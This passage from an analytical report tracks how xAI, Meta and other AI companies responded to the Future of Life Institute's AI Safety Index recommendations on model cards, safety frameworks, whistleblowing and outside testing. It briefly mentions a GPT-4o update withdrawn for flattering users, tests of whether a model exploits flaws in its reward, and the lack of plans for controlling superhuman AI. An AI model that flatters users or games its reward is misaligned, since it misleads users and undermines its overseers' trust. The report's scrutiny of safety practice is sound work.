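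In July 2025, Hendrycks said that xAI had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, but he was responding to criticism that the model had come out without a safety report, not to a rating. Fortune linked that criticism to the ratings by citing the new Summer 2025 Index in its story about the missing report.

His statement doesn't contradict xAI's F for risk assessment in that edition, which did not cover Grok 4. He also gave no results, so the panel would have had little to assess even if it had heard him in time.

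Mistral complained that the institute's method doesn't suit how Mistral develops AI. This is closer to a real objection because it is specific enough for others to test.

### How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta responded

OpenAI was at first less cooperative than xAI and refused to take part in the first Index. By summer 2025 it was giving much fuller answers than xAI. It linked to its policies and named the organisations that had tested its o3 model, including METR and the British and American governments' AI institutes. It also gave a real example of an emergency response, its withdrawal of an update that had made GPT-4o too eager to flatter users.

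OpenAI also used the survey to object to the wording of a question, which listed forms of retaliation and asked which ones the company's policy explicitly prohibited. OpenAI argued that, under established law, a general ban on retaliation already covers dismissal, demotion and pay cuts.

The institute also asked OpenAI and xAI whether they had trained their models to be good at dangerous tasks before testing them, which can reveal how much harm a determined attacker could do. Both said no. OpenAI explained that it had instead tested versions of its models that do not refuse harmful requests, and that this was enough because outsiders can't download its models and retrain them. xAI gave no reason, although it could have made part of the same argument about Grok 3, whose weights it had not released.

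Google DeepMind responded to the first survey with links to its policies, research papers and interviews with its founders, sorted under the survey's headings, instead of answering the questions directly. It did not respond to the next survey but completed the two after that. Meta also sent links in 2024, skipped both 2025 surveys and answered in 2026.

Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's replies to the press were politer than xAI's but not much more informative. Google DeepMind told Reuters that it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". OpenAI said that it shared its safety frameworks and research, invested heavily in safety and tested its models "rigorously". Neither addressed the main finding of the winter edition, that no company had a credible plan for controlling AI more capable than humans. Both companies gave graders more useful information in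 their survey responses, as xAI had until 2026.

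## Has xAI done what the graders recommended?

xAI has followed some of the graders' advice, mainly by publishing documents. It now releases test results with its models, and it has finished the safety framework that was only a draft in July 2025. It had still not published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026, and outsiders can't see whether its safety team has grown. Most of the changes came around legal deadlines or after a broken promise, so there is little sign that the ratings caused them.

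### What the graders asked for

In the first AI Safety Index, reviewers criticised xAI for having no internal board to review major releases. The three editions since then have each given every company a short list of recommendations. The Future of Life Institute presented the July 2025 list as ways to raise scores "with relatively modest effort". It asked xAI to:

- do more risk assessment and publish the evaluations in its next model cards
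- bring its draft safety framework up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's
- publish its whistleblowing policy in full, as OpenAI had done.

It also asked every company for a first concrete plan for controlling the human-level or superhuman AI it hoped to build.

In December 2025 the institute credited xAI with publishing its framework, then asked it to:

- make its risk assessments broader, more rigorous and more independent
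- cover more risks in the framework, set measurable thresholds, and state who is responsible and what they must do when a risk appears
- allow more testing before release than Grok 4 had received.

The July 2026 recommendations are more basic. The institute credited xAI with no progress and told it to build a substantial safety team and engage with existential safety. It also recommended that xAI test whether its models can do AI research and development, and tie its thresholds to binding safeguards and release decisions.

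SaferAI's criticisms amount to a much longer list, because it gave each zero for a commitment missing from the August 2025 framework. The main gaps concerned loss of control, security standards, and oversight by senior managers and the board.

The table shows what happened to the main recommendations.

| Recommendation | What xAI did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Publish test results in model cards (July 2025) | Grok 4 card on 20 August 2025, and cards for later models | Done |
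| Match the leaders' safety frameworks (July 2025) | Final version in August 2025, new versions in December 2025 and June 2026 | Partly done |
| Publish the whistleblowing policy (July 2025) | Not public by 3 June 2026 | Not done |
| Publish a plan for controlling advanced AI (July 2025) | Reviewers found no credible strategy in 2026 | Not done |
| Broaden risk assessments and make them more independent (December 2025) | More tests in 2026, but little sign of independent review | Partly done |
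| Allow more testing before release (December 2025) | Grok 4.1 card does not specify any outside testing | Not visible from outside |
| Tie thresholds to decisions (December 2025 and July 2026) | Not in the December 2025 framework; unclear for the June 2026 version | Not done by December 2025 |
| Build a substantial safety team (July 2026) | No published headcount since summer 2025 | Not visible from outside |
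| Test AI research and development (July 2026) | Results in the Grok 4.5 card of 14 July 2026, with no risk threshold | Partly done |
| Specify security standards (SaferAI) | Some practices listed in December 2025 | Partly done |
| Model loss of control (SaferAI) | Not in the August 2025 framework | Unclear since then |

### Publishing more test results

xAI followed the advice on model cards quickly. The Grok 4 card came 34 days after the July 2025 Index, and in September xAI wrote that it had evaluated Grok 4 Fast's safety-relevant behaviour before releasing it. The habit has lasted. In Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, the coding-tool company that helps train the newer Grok models points readers to a card that covers safeguards as well as capabilities.

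SpaceXAI has also widened its range of tests. For Grok 4.5, it lists two evaluations of hacking and five of biology and chemistry. A month later, for Grok 4.6, it lists four of hacking and seven of biology and chemistry. The added tests don't necessarily make the testing better, but they are a step in the direction the graders wanted.

The July 2026 panel missed some of what xAI had done. Its grading sheet for Risk Assessment covers Grok 4.1, whose model card dates from November 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) came out eight weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence, and gives harmful manipulation its own section alongside weapons and hacking. The panel therefore judged xAI on an old model as well as an old framework, which may partly explain why it found no progress. The newer card would still not have shown whether Grok can do AI research, which the panel wanted xAI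 to test, because that ability is not among the three dual-use risks that xAI assessed.

### Testing whether Grok can do AI research

A model that is good at AI research could speed up the development of its successors so much that nobody can check them properly. The panel described the lack of data on this risk as one of the "gaping holes" in xAI's testing.

xAI now has some data. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI reports on an internal benchmark of 29 tasks based on its engineers' own work. The tasks include debugging the systems that train models, checking training data and working out whether a model is exploiting flaws in how it is rewarded.

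But SpaceXAI treats a high score as a selling point. It calls the section "R&D Enablement" and says one of its goals is to preserve the model's usefulness for AI research. It doesn't specify a score at which it would add safeguards or delay a release.

Other companies have used similar tests to make decisions about risk, according to the grading sheets in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 report. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on a set of research-engineering tasks with an alert threshold and found that the model was below it. Meta concluded that its Muse Spark model was too limited to speed up AI development beyond Meta's ability to evaluate it. Either judgment could be wrong. xAI already has the measurements, so its next step would be to decide what score would concern it.

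The July recommendation probably didn't prompt this testing, because the Grok 4.5 card came out the same month as the report, leaving almost no time to build a benchmark in response. Earlier criticism could have contributed, since Stein-Perlman had pointed out the gap in August 2025.

### Who decides when a model crosses a threshold?

xAI has made less progress on connecting its tests to decisions. Its December 2025 framework did not fix the problem. Whether the June 2026 version makes any threshold binding, or names a senior risk officer or a board committee, is unclear.

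xAI's models have become better at hacking. In August 2025 xAI relied partly on outside tests in which its models did worse than human professionals. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, with its standard safeguards off. The best model in SpaceXAI's comparison, Anthropic's Mythos 5, scored 83.8%. SpaceXAI argues that this ability is most useful to defenders and that the product refuses most clearly harmful requests. But with a model this close to the top, the company needs a clear rule about what level of hacking ability would stop a release.

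xAI's limit on lying has also become harder to follow. The Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 cards list a test called "MASK-Rectified", while the old limit was for MASK. If xAI changed the questions or the scoring, the new results can't be compared directly with the 50% limit.

### Outside testing

Independent testing is hard to assess because xAI discloses little about it. The institute's grading sheet lists outside testing of Grok 4.1 as "not specified". xAI did not have an independent expert review its safety evaluations, but neither did any other company on the sheet.

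xAI does let outsiders measure what its models are good at. Much of the evidence on coding and office work in the Grok 4.6 card comes from firms such as Mercor, Datacurve and Artificial Analysis. SpaceXAI dated the card to launch day and lists only a few results as later additions, so some of these firms probably had access before the release. It could give biosecurity and hacking experts the same access. The hacking suite HackerBench, by contrast, is SpaceXAI's own.

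A bug bounty is another way to bring in outsiders. xAI has one and paid up to $20,000 for critical security flaws, but according to the July 2026 report it excludes problems with how the models behave. A reliable way to make Grok explain how to build a weapon would therefore not qualify. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one in a programme on biological risks.

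### Whistleblowing and the safety team

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to publish their whistleblowing policies in full. Only Anthropic had done so by June 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta had at least shared some details in their survey answers.

xAI may have improved the policy without publishing it. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to give staff an anonymous internal way to report catastrophic risks, which xAI's 2025 procedure lacked. Companies don't have to publish their policies under that law, so xAI could have fixed this problem without outsiders knowing.

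Outsiders know just as little about the safety team. xAI reported four people in summer 2025, and it is unclear who has joined or left since. The recommendation to build a substantial team is only three months old, which is not much time to recruit specialists. xAI could settle the question by naming the person in charge and publishing a headcount. Safety research credited to named staff would be even better evidence.

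### Did the ratings cause any of the changes?

The dates alone can't answer this, because another pressure was present each time xAI made a major change.

| xAI's change | Latest Index before it | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Draft framework, 10 February 2025 | December 2024 | Seoul commitments, due at the Paris summit that month |
| Final framework and Grok 4 card, 20 August 2025 | 17 July 2025 | xAI's missed deadline of 10 May; press criticism from July; EU duties for general-purpose AI from 2 August |
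| New framework, 30 December 2025 | Earlier in December 2025 | California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force from 1 January 2026 |
| Rewritten framework, 30 June 2026 | December 2025 | EU enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

The strongest evidence that the ratings influenced xAI comes from August 2025. The Index had recommended published evaluations and a better framework, and xAI produced both within five weeks. But xAI had already promised the framework and, according to its adviser Dan Hendrycks, had tested Grok 4. Fortune also asked about the missing system card on the day the Index came out. At the end of July, xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU code, which gave it another reason to finish the framework.

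The framework's content also suggests that xAI wasn't following the Index. The institute had asked xAI to match Anthropic and OpenAI, but SaferAI found that the final version made weaker promises about outside testing and emergencies than the draft did. A company trying to please its graders would be unlikely to weaken those promises. The ratings may still have added to the pressure to publish something, partly because journalists cited them.

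The law explains the December version better than the graders' recommendations do, because xAI wrote that version to comply with the California act and issued it two days before the act took effect. The June 2026 version came before that summer's Index, and its terms match the EU code. The act and the code cover much of what the graders recommend, including published test results and, under the EU code, independent evaluators in most cases. When xAI does something that is both recommended by the graders and covered by these rules, outsiders can't tell which it was following.

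The best evidence of the graders' influence is therefore whether xAI does things that only they ask for. By June 2026, xAI had not published its whistleblowing policy or, as far as the reviewers could tell, a plan for controlling superhuman AI. It also stopped answering the institute's survey. This suggests that the ratings by themselves have little influence on xAI.

Several kinds of evidence could change that conclusion:

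- Internal messages or dated drafts could show whether staff discussed the grades when they decided what to publish.
- A public statement from xAI that it made a change because of a grader's criticism would help, although companies have an incentive to sound responsive.
- xAI could hire an independent auditor early. Under an Illinois law described in the institute's report, large developers need a yearly outside audit from 2028, so an audit before then would be harder to attribute to that law.

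Other companies' behaviour also suggests that the Index's advice has limited influence. In July 2025 the institute told Z.ai and DeepSeek to publish safety frameworks, and neither had done so a year later. But legal pressure doesn't always work quickly either. Mistral, which is based in the EU, had no published framework by June 2026, two months before EU enforcement was due to start.

### Why did Meta improve?

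Meta is a good comparison because it started in almost the same position as xAI. In July 2025 the institute gave Meta two of the recommendations it gave xAI, on publishing evaluations and on whistleblowing, and in December the two companies' scores were 0.07 points apart.

Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place says less than its score does. It would have come fourth even with its December score, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that. But its score did go up, and the letter grades show where:

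- Information Sharing: D- to D+ (up 0.6)
- Safety Frameworks: D+ to C- (up 0.4)
- Risk Assessment: D to D+ (up 0.3)
- Governance: D to D+ (up 0.3)
- Current Harms: D+ to D- (down 0.6)

Meta's score rose by 0.22. Its net gain of 1.0 point, divided by six domains, accounts for 0.17 of that, and the rest comes from decimals that the letter grades don't show.

Reviewers credited Meta with more internal and external evaluations and a more detailed framework, particularly on identifying risks and working out how they could lead to harm. They also noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. Meta completed the survey for the first time, as the institute had asked in December.

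Meta's report on Muse Spark links test results to decisions in the way reviewers want xAI to. According to the grading sheet, Meta found that the model without safeguards reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It then added safeguards, judged that they reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model on that basis. Meta also named eight outside organisations that helped with testing or threat analysis.

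The institute appears to be mistaken in praising Meta for bug bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", because its own grading sheet describes a programme restricted to privacy and security flaws. Meta also had not done everything the graders wanted. It had not published its whistleblowing policy, and reviewers criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for giving its board no power over releases.

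The contrast with xAI is also somewhat unfair, because the panel graded Meta on its new model and xAI on documents that xAI had already replaced. Up-to-date evidence would probably have narrowed the gap but not closed it, since Meta answered the survey and explained how its test results affected a release. California's law applies to both companies and the Index gave them similar advice, so neither explains why only Meta improved. The change in leadership is a more plausible explanation, although the reviewers observed only that the new attitude followed it.
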